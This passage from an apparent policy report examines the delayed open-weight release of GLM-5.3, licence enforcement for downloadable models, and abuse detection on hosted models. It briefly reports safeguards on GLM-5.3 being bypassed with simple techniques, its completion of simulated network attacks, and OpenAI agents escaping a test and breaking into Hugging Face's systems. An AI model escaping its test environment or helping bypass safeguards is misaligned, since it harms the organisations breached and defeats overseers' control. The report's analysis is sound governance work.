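Zhipu said it would use the time partly to strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen list screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the weights.

Tests of the published weights suggest that those refusals were weak. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios and completed three at least once. It moved between machines on simulated networks and wrote its own tools to extract data. Zhipu had designed the safeguards to allow authorised security testing, so some of this compliance may have been intended. But Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards with simple techniques in most of their attempts. Neither group tested the earlier version, so the refusals may have been even weaker before the delay.

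The delay could also give defenders time to repair their systems. According to SiliconANGLE, Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including one in code written 40 years earlier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of the flaws found by Zhipu's models were rated critical or high. Two weeks is short for repairs, because maintainers have to write a fix for each flaw and users have to install it. Project Glasswing's members had about five months, and two more weeks add only 7% to 12% to the four-to-seven-month gap that AISI measured between closed and open models.

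Finally, a delay gives the developer time to reconsider. Zhipu already knew about the model's abilities when it announced the date, and it published the weights exactly two weeks later. Only a finding much worse than expected would have justified missing the date. GLM-5.3 would count as green in the November framework only if it remained acceptably safe after others had removed its refusals. Tse and colleagues cite the release as an example of structured access, but they give no results from the partners' tests and do not explain why the model qualified for full release.

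Cornelißen concludes that outsiders cannot judge what Zhipu achieved in the two weeks, and considers the delay the main news because the company usually publishes quickly. This view has some merit, because Zhipu has now publicly accepted that hacking ability can be a reason to wait, and critics can hold it to that when it releases a stronger model.

### An example of the value of waiting

An invented example can show when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose publishing a model brings 12 units of benefit now, or 10 after a delay. If the model is dangerous, publishing it also causes 100 units of harm. Tests during the delay flag 80% of dangerous models and never flag a safe one. The developer keeps any flagged model private.

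Say there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. Publishing now brings 12 units of benefit and an average of 10 units of harm, so it is worth 2. Waiting can turn out in three ways:

- The model is safe (90%). The developer publishes it for a benefit of 10, which adds 9 units to the average.
- The model is dangerous and the tests catch it (8%). Nobody gains or loses anything.
- The model is dangerous and the tests miss it (2%). The net loss is 90, which takes 1.8 units off the average.

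Waiting is therefore worth 7.2. More generally, if p is the chance of danger, publishing now is worth 12 − 100p, and waiting is worth 10(1 − p) − 90 × 0.2p, or 10 − 28p. The two are equal when p is 2/72, or about 2.8%.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Publish now | Wait and test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 9.7 | Publish now |
| 10% | 2 | 7.2 | Wait and test |
| 30% | −18 | 1.6 | Wait and test |
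| 40% | −28 | −1.2 | Keep the weights private |

If the chance that a model is dangerous is above about 36% before testing, it remains too high even after the model passes the tests. The three best choices look much like the green, yellow and red zones. To set the boundaries between them, a developer has to estimate the chance of danger, the size of the harm and the quality of its tests.

The result depends heavily on whether the tests work and whether the developer acts on them. At a 10% chance of danger, if the tests detect only 20% of dangerous models, waiting is worth 1.8, slightly less than publishing now. If the developer will publish on a fixed date whatever it finds, testing keeps no dangerous model from being released, and waiting is worth zero. Giving defenders early access could make even that delay worthwhile if they used the time to prevent more than a fifth of the harm.

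The size of the harm matters as much as its likelihood. If a dangerous release would cause 1,000 units of harm, waiting is better once the chance of danger exceeds about 0.25%. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, this release adds less harm. If it adds only 25 units, the break-even chance rises to about 17%.

The delay to GLM-5.3 probably did little harm because subscribers could already use the model. It is less clear how likely the delay was to catch any problems.

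The example also counts everyone's gains and losses, but a company might count only its own. Suppose the developer receives all the benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm. At a 10% chance of danger, publishing now is worth 11 to the developer and waiting is worth 9, so the developer publishes, even though waiting would be better for everyone overall. This is the usual economic argument for government involvement, though it does not settle what a government should do.

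### Should governments restrict open weights?

In 2024, NTIA advised the US government to monitor open weights and be ready to act later, but not to restrict them yet. Its main reason was a lack of evidence, and that reason is now weaker for hacking. Axios reports that the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government, although such agents don't necessarily run on open-weight models.

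A government that only monitors will often learn about a danger too late to prevent a model's release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. A warning at that point can still help hospitals and banks prepare. Monitoring would be more useful if governments could test models before release, which requires either the developer's agreement or a law.

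Tiered release lets some people use a dangerous capability and keeps it from others. Zhipu did this temporarily. OpenAI and Anthropic do it for as long as they offer the model, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Even these longer restrictions protect the public only until somebody publishes an equally capable model, so their value depends on how well defenders use the time they gain.

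Opponents of restriction argue that it weakens safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said it investigated the breach with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests, according to Axios. Open weights helped a defender here when closed models did not. But GLM-5.2 was already public, so the case does not show that defenders needed the weights of a model twice as good at building attacks. Closed providers could also fix the problem by refusing fewer requests from verified defenders. OpenAI had moved in that direction in June, when it made its cybersecurity model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports.

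Opponents also worry about the concentration of power. Thinking Machines argues that without strong open models, the expertise to train and run AI could become concentrated in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand, adapt or govern it. GLM-5.3 gives this some support, because its gains came from the kind of further training that outsiders can attempt on public weights. But hardware limits how far the power spreads. Uncompressed, GLM-5.3 takes up about 1,500 gigabytes, and Cornelißen found that even the most heavily compressed version, which performs noticeably worse, needs 217. Publishing such a model may still be worthwhile, but it mostly shifts power from a few laboratories to more companies, governments and well-funded groups, some of which will be criminal.

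Cornelißen uses the same hardware figures to argue that the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, since anyone who can afford the machines could have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. This argument is persuasive if the attacker can stay unnoticed on a hosted service, but less so if the provider would close their account.

A more ambitious argument is that open weights will cause some extra misuse but are worth it because they help with larger dangers, such as AI systems escaping human control or a company or government using AI to seize power. Open weights let many independent researchers study how models go wrong, and they make it harder for one organisation to have the only capable system. Societies recover from the harm done by fraud and break-ins, but they might not recover from the larger disasters.

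The argument depends on very small probabilities. Suppose open weights cause 1 extra unit of misuse harm a year and cut the yearly chance of a 1,000-unit disaster by 0.2 percentage points. On average they then prevent 2 units of harm a year, more than they cause. If they cut the chance by only 0.05 points, they prevent half a unit, less than they cause. Nobody can measure changes that small. Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open weights make loss of control more likely than closed release does, but this is not evidence that they make it less likely. Publishing weights could even increase the danger if it pushes other developers to move faster and test less. The argument also assumes that society can recover from misuse, which is plausible for fraud but much less so for an engineered pandemic. The argument is therefore strongest for models that add little biological risk.

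### Rivalry between companies and countries

Most of the companies and officials in this debate also have something to gain from it. Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source programmers should have advanced defensive tools too. Zhipu promised to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to its models. It was also selling subscriptions at $18 to $168 a month, and no other company could host the model while Zhipu held back the weights. Its two-week delay was close to Moonshot's eleven days with Kimi K3.1 Pro and about what a company might choose for commercial reasons alone, so it is little evidence of how much safety mattered to Zhipu.

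Closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite interest, because they lose customers when a cheaper open model does similar work. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape" and linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, citing Kimi K3's failures in the British and American government tests. But Kimi K3 was weaker than GLM-5.3 at building attacks. Brockman's warning was self-interested, but later tests of GLM-5.3 give it some support.

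National rivalry makes restraint harder still. In August, the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, according to Axios. If the United States stopped American companies from publishing weights, people could still download Chinese models, and American developers would lose users to them. China would face the same problem if it restricted its own companies. Some Americans think their country can be careful without falling behind. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacks the advanced chips and data to compete at the frontier. But a model can be dangerous without leading the field, and GLM-5.3 scored well below the best closed models at building attacks.

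"Others will publish it anyway" is sometimes an excuse, but the claim can be roughly checked for GLM-5.3. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking, on 4 November. If Moonshot would have done so regardless, Zhipu could have kept a similar ability out of public hands for at most about ten weeks by never publishing GLM-5.3. That is five times as long as the delay it chose, and defenders could have used the time. Zhipu would have lost users, while most of the benefit would have gone to other people.

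## Licences and use policies for downloadable models

Zhipu could not recall GLM-5.3 after publishing the weights, but like most developers, it attached legal terms to them. Such terms can forbid harmful uses or require large companies to pay and products to name the model they use. They are easy to write, but it is much harder to make them affect what people do with copies the developer cannot see.

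### Four kinds of terms

| Choice | Where the limits on use are | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence | There are none | DeepSeek's R1, under MIT |
| Permissive licence plus an acceptable use policy | On a separate page, outside the licence | Most of Alibaba's Qwen models, under Apache 2.0 |
| Behavioural-use licence | In the licence, as conditions of permission | BigScience's BLOOM |
| Custom licence | Wherever the developer puts them, often next to commercial conditions | GLM-5.3, Meta's Llama models |

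The MIT licence lets people use, copy, change and sell what it covers. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) keeps the central wording, which allows anyone "to deal in the Software without restriction".

A developer that wants to keep a standard licence but discourage abuse can publish a separate acceptable use policy. Google did this for its Gemma models, with a list of forbidden uses that included "Facilitating methods of harassment or bullying".

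A behavioural-use licence includes a list of forbidden uses. BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, forbids using its work "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, found similar clauses, some of them nearly identical, in many licences. They also built a website that assembles such a licence from ten compulsory clauses, including a ban on use "For weaponry or warfare", and 15 optional ones. People made more than 300 licences with the website in 14 months.

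Custom licences often also protect the developer's income. Meta's Llama licence limits commercial use by companies with very many users and forbids using the model to train competing ones. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, offers its larger FLUX.2 models free only for personal and research use and releases the smallest under Apache 2.0, according to its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). Companies can buy a licence to run certain FLUX models themselves. The *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require these companies to report usage and to delete the model when the licence ends, though Black Forest Labs would have trouble checking that they had deleted it.

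Permissive licences are the most common. McDuff and colleagues looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Standard open-source licences covered 61.5% of these and behavioural-use licences 12.1%.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, report that Google and Meta switched to Apache 2.0 in 2026, while leading Chinese developers added conditions to their licences. Companies that sell hosting or fine-tuning of Kimi K3 need a commercial agreement with Moonshot. The MiniMax M3 licence requires an agreement above a certain revenue and lists forbidden uses. Most of these new conditions seem to be about money rather than misuse.

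### GLM-5.3's security review

Zhipu published GLM-5.2 under the plain MIT licence. The GLM-5.3 licence has nearly the same text but adds one condition. A company that sells "Model as a Service" and has combined revenue with its affiliates above $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months "must pass Z.AI's security review before using the Software" for any commercial purpose.

Selling a model as a service means letting customers run or fine-tune it with real control over the inputs, settings or training data. *GLM-5.3*, an article from the Italian company noze, notes that this definition excludes products that build the model into a particular feature and services that only forward requests to a copy hosted by someone else. A retailer with $20 billion in revenue could therefore use GLM-5.3 in its shopping assistant without a review. A cloud company with the same revenue that rents out models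 would need a review, even if it only wanted to use GLM-5.3 in its own shopping assistant.

Brand and Lambert point out that the English text does not define "affiliates", though the Chinese text uses a term defined in Chinese law. Zhipu decides what the review covers and how to carry it out, as long as it does so reasonably. This discretion alone means the licence does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

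The condition makes some sense as a safety measure, because hosts control how most people use a model this large. But it covers only the largest hosts, which usually have security teams already. Small hosts that don't check their customers need no review, even though criminals would be more likely to use them. Zhipu also sells access to GLM-5.3, so the condition gives it some power over its biggest potential competitors.

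Zhipu published the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under the unmodified MIT licence, which has no such condition. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times.

### Why bans on use are hard to enforce

An open-source licence normally works through copyright. Copying someone's program without permission infringes their copyright, and the licence gives permission on certain conditions. Anyone who breaks a condition loses that permission and can be sued. But if a model's weights aren't protected by copyright, people don't need permission to copy them, so the developer can't enforce the licence's conditions by withdrawing permission.

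Copyright protects the work of human authors, but an algorithm sets the values of a model's weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) says weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, although courts have not settled the question. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation takes the same view in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, calling a file of weights "basically data at that point."

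A developer can rely on contract law, but a contract binds only people who have agreed to it. A model hub can show the terms and require people to accept them before downloading, but someone who gets the same file from a colleague or a torrent has not agreed to them.

Policies on a separate web page may also be hard to enforce, because American courts are reluctant to bind people to terms they could have missed while using a website. In 2014, a US appeals court refused to hold a Barnes & Noble customer to terms that the bookseller had linked at the bottom of its web pages. Qwen's usage policy is even easier to miss. Chae and colleagues found no mention of it in the models' cards or licences, so someone could download a Qwen model without learning that the policy exists.

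The policy may also contradict the licence. Apache 2.0 gives broad permission, and its conditions do not include obeying the developer's use policy. A user accused of breaking the policy could answer that the licence allowed what they did. Chae and colleagues conclude that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for such limits. Black Forest Labs may have the same problem with its smallest models, since its *Usage Policy* (2026) covers FLUX models in general. A developer that wants a ban to be binding is better off writing it into the licence and asking users to accept it when they download the model.

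Software licences are unclear about what counts as a derivative. Fine-tuning a model is a fairly easy case, but it is harder to say whether the terms should also apply to a second model trained on the first model's answers. Thinking Machines trained a model this way, using records of Kimi K3's reasoning.

Finally, the developer cannot see how people use downloaded copies, so it will rarely learn that someone has broken the terms.

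### The few cases on record

No developer is publicly known to have won a court case against someone who broke a ban on harmful use of downloaded weights. Black Forest Labs says it sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models, but it does not name them or describe the results. Meta has reportedly sent a legal notice over the use of its Llama models, which suggests it is willing to enforce its terms but does not establish whether a court would uphold them.

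The best-documented dispute was about credit rather than harm. In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that an outside developer found out within hours by intercepting traffic from Cursor's app and reading the model's name in it. Cursor had blocked such interception for its previous model.

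Kimi K2.5 has an MIT licence with one added condition, quoted by a commenter on Hacker News. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 and had reported revenue above that limit, but its interface showed only the name Composer 2, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2.5, first raised concerns about the licence. It later confirmed that Cursor had authorised access through Fireworks AI, which hosts models, and said it was proud to have provided the foundation. A Cursor co-founder called the omission a mistake, and the company said it would name the base model next time.

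Publicity got results here within days, without a court case. It worked because Cursor is a well-known company with customers and investors to reassure, and because it had left the model's name where an outsider could read it. A fraud ring is unlikely to have a public reputation to protect or to leave the model's name visible.

### Terms on the 500 most-downloaded models

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 85% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, either in the licence or in a separate document mentioned in the model card.

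The count leaves out Qwen because its model pages don't link to the policy. Qwen accounts for 19.2% of the 500 models, so including it would nearly double the share of models with a policy, to about 40%. Leaving it out makes sense if the purpose is to measure what a user would find. Alibaba could remove much of the shortfall by adding a link to its model cards, though the conflict with Apache 2.0 would remain.

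Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. The amount of safety information depended mostly on the developer, with Meta and Google typically writing more and Qwen less. Three-quarters of the models had some safety information, but it was often a general warning that the model might produce harmful content. Such warnings didn't say what the developer had tested, so they would be of little use to a hospital choosing between two models.

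### How restrictions drop out of modified models

Many people use versions of the 500 leading models that somebody else has changed. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, studied what happens to a model's terms when others build on it. In October 2025, they collected the records of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face. They used tags, model cards and repository names to work out which models came from which, and found just over a million direct links between a model and its derivative.

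A program then searched each licence for prohibitions near words for harms such as surveillance or malware, and for known behavioural-use licences. Xu and colleagues checked it on 200 licence texts that a person and a language model had labelled. The program found 91% of the licences that restricted harmful use, and 96% of the licences it flagged did restrict it.

One study followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful use. It covered up to ten derivation steps, each a single act of fine-tuning, merging, compressing or similar. In the fitted curve, the share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps, falling to about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

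A use restriction can be lost as people modify and share a model. Suppose a company fine-tunes a restricted model on legal documents, a hobbyist compresses the result, and a third person merges it with another model. The original's abilities carry over each time because they are in the weights, but the restriction carries over only if each person copies it onto the new model's page. The hobbyist, for example, may leave the licence field blank.

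Some people also replace a restrictive licence with a permissive one. Merged models had a permissive licence in 6.6% of cases when their parent models were a mix of restricted and unrestricted, and in 4.5% of cases when all the parents that the researchers could classify were restricted. Missing information was a much more common problem.

The same researchers separately measured how many descendants anyone could audit, meaning that the public record was good enough to work out which terms applied. For example, a restricted model openly relabelled as MIT is auditable even though it shows no restriction, because an auditor can see the contradiction. A model that does show a restriction can still be impossible to audit if another of its ancestors has no stated terms.

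By this measure, only 38% of models were auditable one step from the original. The share fluctuated around half between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. Xu and colleagues call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because it is the first at which fewer than a fifth of models are auditable. The name may be too reassuring, since an auditor would already fail with most models after a single step.

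Both measures cover only what is visible. An obligation may still apply in law after people stop stating it, and a model with no visible restriction may be doing no harm. The audit also covers one hub at one time and excludes repositories with restricted access, some of which may require users to accept terms first.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues studied packages under the GPL on PyPI, the main public library of Python software packages. The GPL requires people who distribute modified versions to keep the same terms. They scored the licences of packages that depended on these, directly or indirectly, from 0 for fully permissive to 1 for the GPL. The average fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. Software packages normally include a machine-readable list of the packages they need, so a tool can trace them back to the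 original licence.

The comparison supports the idea that machine-readable links help, but less strongly than Xu and colleagues suggest. The change at the first step is about the same size in both cases, and the difference appears only later. The two studies also use different measures, an average score for one kind of licence and the share of models showing another kind. The GPL was written to pass from one version to the next, and programmers have had decades to get used to it.

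### Keeping the terms attached

Hugging Face could require everyone who uploads a model to declare its terms. Xu and colleagues simulated this requirement for models with missing information. In one version, Hugging Face filled in missing terms by copying those of an earlier model in the chain. The horizon stayed at seven steps until the policy covered at least half of these models, because many chains contain no stated terms to copy.

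In another version, the hub required definite terms for every model it reached and treated a model as restricted if none of its ancestors had any. The horizon moved to an average of 8.5 steps when the hub reached half the models and 19.8 when it reached three-quarters. This is better, but the default fills gaps in the record with terms that may be wrong. A harmless model whose author forgot to fill in a form would count as restricted. A real uploader could also choose MIT from the menu just to get past the form, which the simulation does not account for.

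Mandatory declarations are still worth having, mainly for the first few steps, where Xu and colleagues note that most models are found. A short form would catch many unintentional omissions. Requiring people to accept the terms before downloading would also help with the contract problem, at least for the first person to receive the file.

Machine-readable terms would let software copy and check licences automatically. A tool that compresses a model could copy the licence to the new version, and a company's purchasing system could warn that a model is for research only. Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence for models that includes the use policy as an attachment, so the two no longer conflict. They also want hubs to pass on information about the models a derivative came from when someone uploads it. Xu and colleagues go further, suggesting signed records of each step or terms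 embedded in the weights. These tools are at an early stage, and someone who wants to remove the record can convert the file with software that ignores it.

A fingerprint is a hidden pattern in a model's weights or behaviour that lets its developer recognise a derivative. It could have revealed Composer 2's origin even if Cursor had hidden the model's name. A watermark might connect a fake photograph to the model that made it. Tse and colleagues report that fingerprints and watermarks are harder to maintain in open-weight models than in hosted ones. Even a perfect fingerprint would identify only the model, so the developer would still have to find the product and show that its owner had used the model in a forbidden way.

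A fingerprint is therefore more useful for conditions about credit and payment, where the breach consists mostly of running the model in a large commercial product. For bans on harmful use, declarations and machine-readable terms are probably better value because they help people who are willing to comply.

### The open-source objection

Many open-source programmers oppose use restrictions, even on uses they dislike. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a licence cannot discriminate between fields of activity, so one that bans military use is not open source. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the Free Software Foundation classed the Llama 3.1 licence as nonfree in January 2025.

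Part of the objection is practical. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that these licences are unfamiliar and often contain elaborate restrictions that are "difficult to interpret". Under BigScience's clause, for example, a film critic who uses the model to write a savage review has arguably disparaged someone. A company that builds on five models may also have to reconcile five sets of restrictions. Standard clauses, which McDuff and colleagues favour, would make the restrictions easier to reconcile but would not make their wording clearer.

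Another objection, one of principle, is that a private company should not decide which lawful activities other people may pursue. A clause against weaponry restricts a defence ministry acting within the law, but a terrorist will ignore it. Most of the worst uses are already crimes, and someone willing to risk prison for fraud is unlikely to worry about a licence.

The Linux Foundation has responded with a simpler licence, OpenMDW 1.1, released in May 2026. It covers copyright, patents, databases and trade secrets in one file, so users have less reason to doubt that they have the rights they need. It does not restrict how people use the model. Nvidia has adopted it in place of its own terms, though Fontana sees no strong reason to prefer it to Apache 2.0.

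Supporters of use restrictions can reply that most organisations are not criminals and do read licences. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* tells companies that the licence is often the first legal issue to check with an open-weight model, and that they should confirm it permits their planned use. A company that ignores this advice may later have trouble with a customer, an insurer or a buyer of the business, so the terms can have an effect even if the developer never sues.

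This reply is convincing for legal but risky uses by organisations that have a reputation to protect and a legal department. Several behavioural-use licences forbid medical advice from a system that lacks the necessary accreditation. A hospital's lawyers would probably stop a project that broke such a clause, even though the model's developer would never hear about it.

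## Verifying and policing users of hosted models

The provider of a hosted model can enforce its terms more easily than the developer of a downloadable one, because it sees every request and can close accounts. But it has to work out who its users are and what they intend from little more than an email address, a card number and the text of their requests.

### Identity checks and usage tiers

Most customers sign up with an email address or phone number and a payment card, all of which criminals can fake, buy or steal. In 2025, OpenAI began asking some API customers for government identity documents before letting them use certain models. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder to open dozens of accounts with one passport.

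"Know your customer" rules require banks to check who their customers are, and some researchers want cloud companies to do the same. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that such checks suit a company renting thousands of chips to one firm for months. They are harder to apply to an API, where software sends huge numbers of small requests on behalf of many customers.

Providers tend to check customers more closely when those customers can do more. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Nvidia promises to screen the identity of "users with high output needs" and to cap how often people can send requests. OpenAI and Anthropic put API customers in usage tiers, with higher limits for those who have spent more. Tiers limit what a new account can do before the provider has reason to trust it, but someone can get around the limits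 by opening more accounts.

Providers also exclude whole countries. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Users can get around a simple location check with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from somewhere else.

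### From a flagged request to a ban

Once an account is open, classifiers screen its requests and the model's answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers for hacking that block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of attacks, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably innocent, so that someone who finds a small gap in the filter will usually reach only harmless material. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

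Blocking requests one at a time misses abuse that is visible only across many of them. Anthropic therefore also looks for patterns afterwards and keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate.

Human reviewers are needed because even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when abuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 are abusive, and its software flags 90% of the abusive accounts and 0.5% of the honest ones. It will flag 9,000 abusive accounts and about 50,000 honest ones, so about five out of six flags will be wrong. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 9,800 hours. If the reviewers clear 95% of the honest accounts and ban 95% of the abusive ones, about 2,500 of the 11,000 accounts they ban will still be honest.

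A warning makes sense when the customer may have misunderstood a rule, or when a business has one badly behaved user. It makes less sense for a fraud ring, which would use the time to move to new accounts. Suspension stops the abuse at once, but it can also take down an honest company's product without notice.

OpenAI and Anthropic let banned users appeal. An appeal is most useful when the customer knows what they are accused of and someone new reviews the evidence. Providers have a reason to say little, because detailed explanations teach real abusers how to avoid detection. They could at least name the rule and the rough date of the alleged violation, which would help an honest customer more than an abuser. Research safe harbours would not help most wrongly banned customers, because they are not researchers.

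### Sharing information and going to court

A banned user can go to a competitor the same day. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of abuse with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Since June 2026, it has also promised to tell the US government quickly about serious misuse patterns and ways around its safeguards. Sharing makes a ban harder to escape, even for someone banned by mistake, so companies should share evidence that others can check, not just names.

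Providers seldom sue people who abuse their models. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people, alleging that they had used stolen customer credentials to access its hosted OpenAI models and bypass their safeguards. A US court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft later named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A lawsuit can let a provider seize an abuser's website even when the abuser lives outside the court's jurisdiction, but it is too slow and expensive for ordinary cases.

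### The influence operations OpenAI banned

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts behind two covert propaganda campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian campaign Dark Clark and the Iranian one Bogus Bylines. The operators of both used VPNs to reach ChatGPT.

The Russian group ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Local employees, who apparently didn't know who they were working for, wrote much of what it published. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. But they mostly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).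 OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 for impact, the first it had disrupted at that level.

The Iranian group invented seven journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The group's batches of social media comments attracted little attention.

The bans probably inconvenienced both groups more than they disabled them, since people can write reports and polish articles with another model. The monitoring may have achieved more, because the operators drafted their internal reports in ChatGPT and so gave OpenAI an account of their campaign, which it passed to the authorities. OpenAI would have learned none of this if the operators had used a downloaded model.

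Monitoring was also slow or incomplete. The fake journalists published for about 15 months, from the earliest Iranian article in July 2025 to the latest in October 2026.

### Copying a model through false accounts

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude, and in 2026 it repeatedly accused Chinese developers of using fake accounts to get around the ban.

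In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, it told US senators about a distillation campaign by Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. In September, it gave a much higher count for Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

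| Accusation in 2026 | Developer | Exchanges with Claude | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | |
| June | Alibaba, April to June | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba, May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |

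The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added. All the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips.

The February campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for an honest developer. Many accounts belonged to resellers that offer Claude where Anthropic does not. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the copying with other customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Because the resellers also used cloud companies that offer Claude, no single company could see all the traffic.

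Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, some of which shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. A single request to analyse data is innocent, but tens of thousands of near-identical ones from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training material. Details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

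Anthropic responded by tightening checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the false accounts had exploited most. The tighter checks make access harder for the groups those programmes were meant to help, and they did not end the problem. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories and described the use of stolen credit cards and API keys, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Sign-up checks are less likely to catch a stolen key, because its real owner has already passed them.

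Copying matters for misuse because most of the accused companies publish weights. Anthropic argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and that publishing its weights would spread the copied abilities further. Its figures do not show how much of any published model's ability came from Claude.

### Users of someone else's app

Many people use a hosted model through a product built by another company. That company holds the API account, and the model provider normally expects it to make its users follow the rules. This expectation does not settle who is legally responsible if the company fails to do so.

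The model provider and the app developer have different information about a user. Suppose 50,000 pupils use a homework app and one asks it to write malware. The provider can see the request and which app sent it, but not which pupil typed it. The developer can look up the pupil but cannot tell whether the same person is trying other apps.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs both let developers send a code for each user, such as a scrambled version of an account number. If a homework company with 50,000 pupils sends these codes, the provider can ask the company to deal with one pupil without learning the pupil's name. Without the codes, the provider can only block individual requests, warn the company or cut off all 50,000 pupils.

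This arrangement relies on the developer being honest. Anthropic says some Chinese laboratories secretly sent their customers' prompts to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' output. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, these prompts included sensitive military and government material. The customers did not know which company was processing their prompts, and Anthropic had not agreed to serve them.

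Ansari studied 20 methods of monitoring and controlling models in use, based on documents from four companies. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. But Ansari concludes that the methods work only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### Checks on hosted fine-tuning

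Because fine-tuning can weaken a hosted model's refusals, the provider needs extra checks. It can make them at three points:

1. Before training, it screens the uploaded examples. OpenAI has used moderation software for this since it opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023.
2. After training, it tests whether the new model complies with harmful requests that the original refused.
3. While the customer uses the model, it continues to scan requests and answers.

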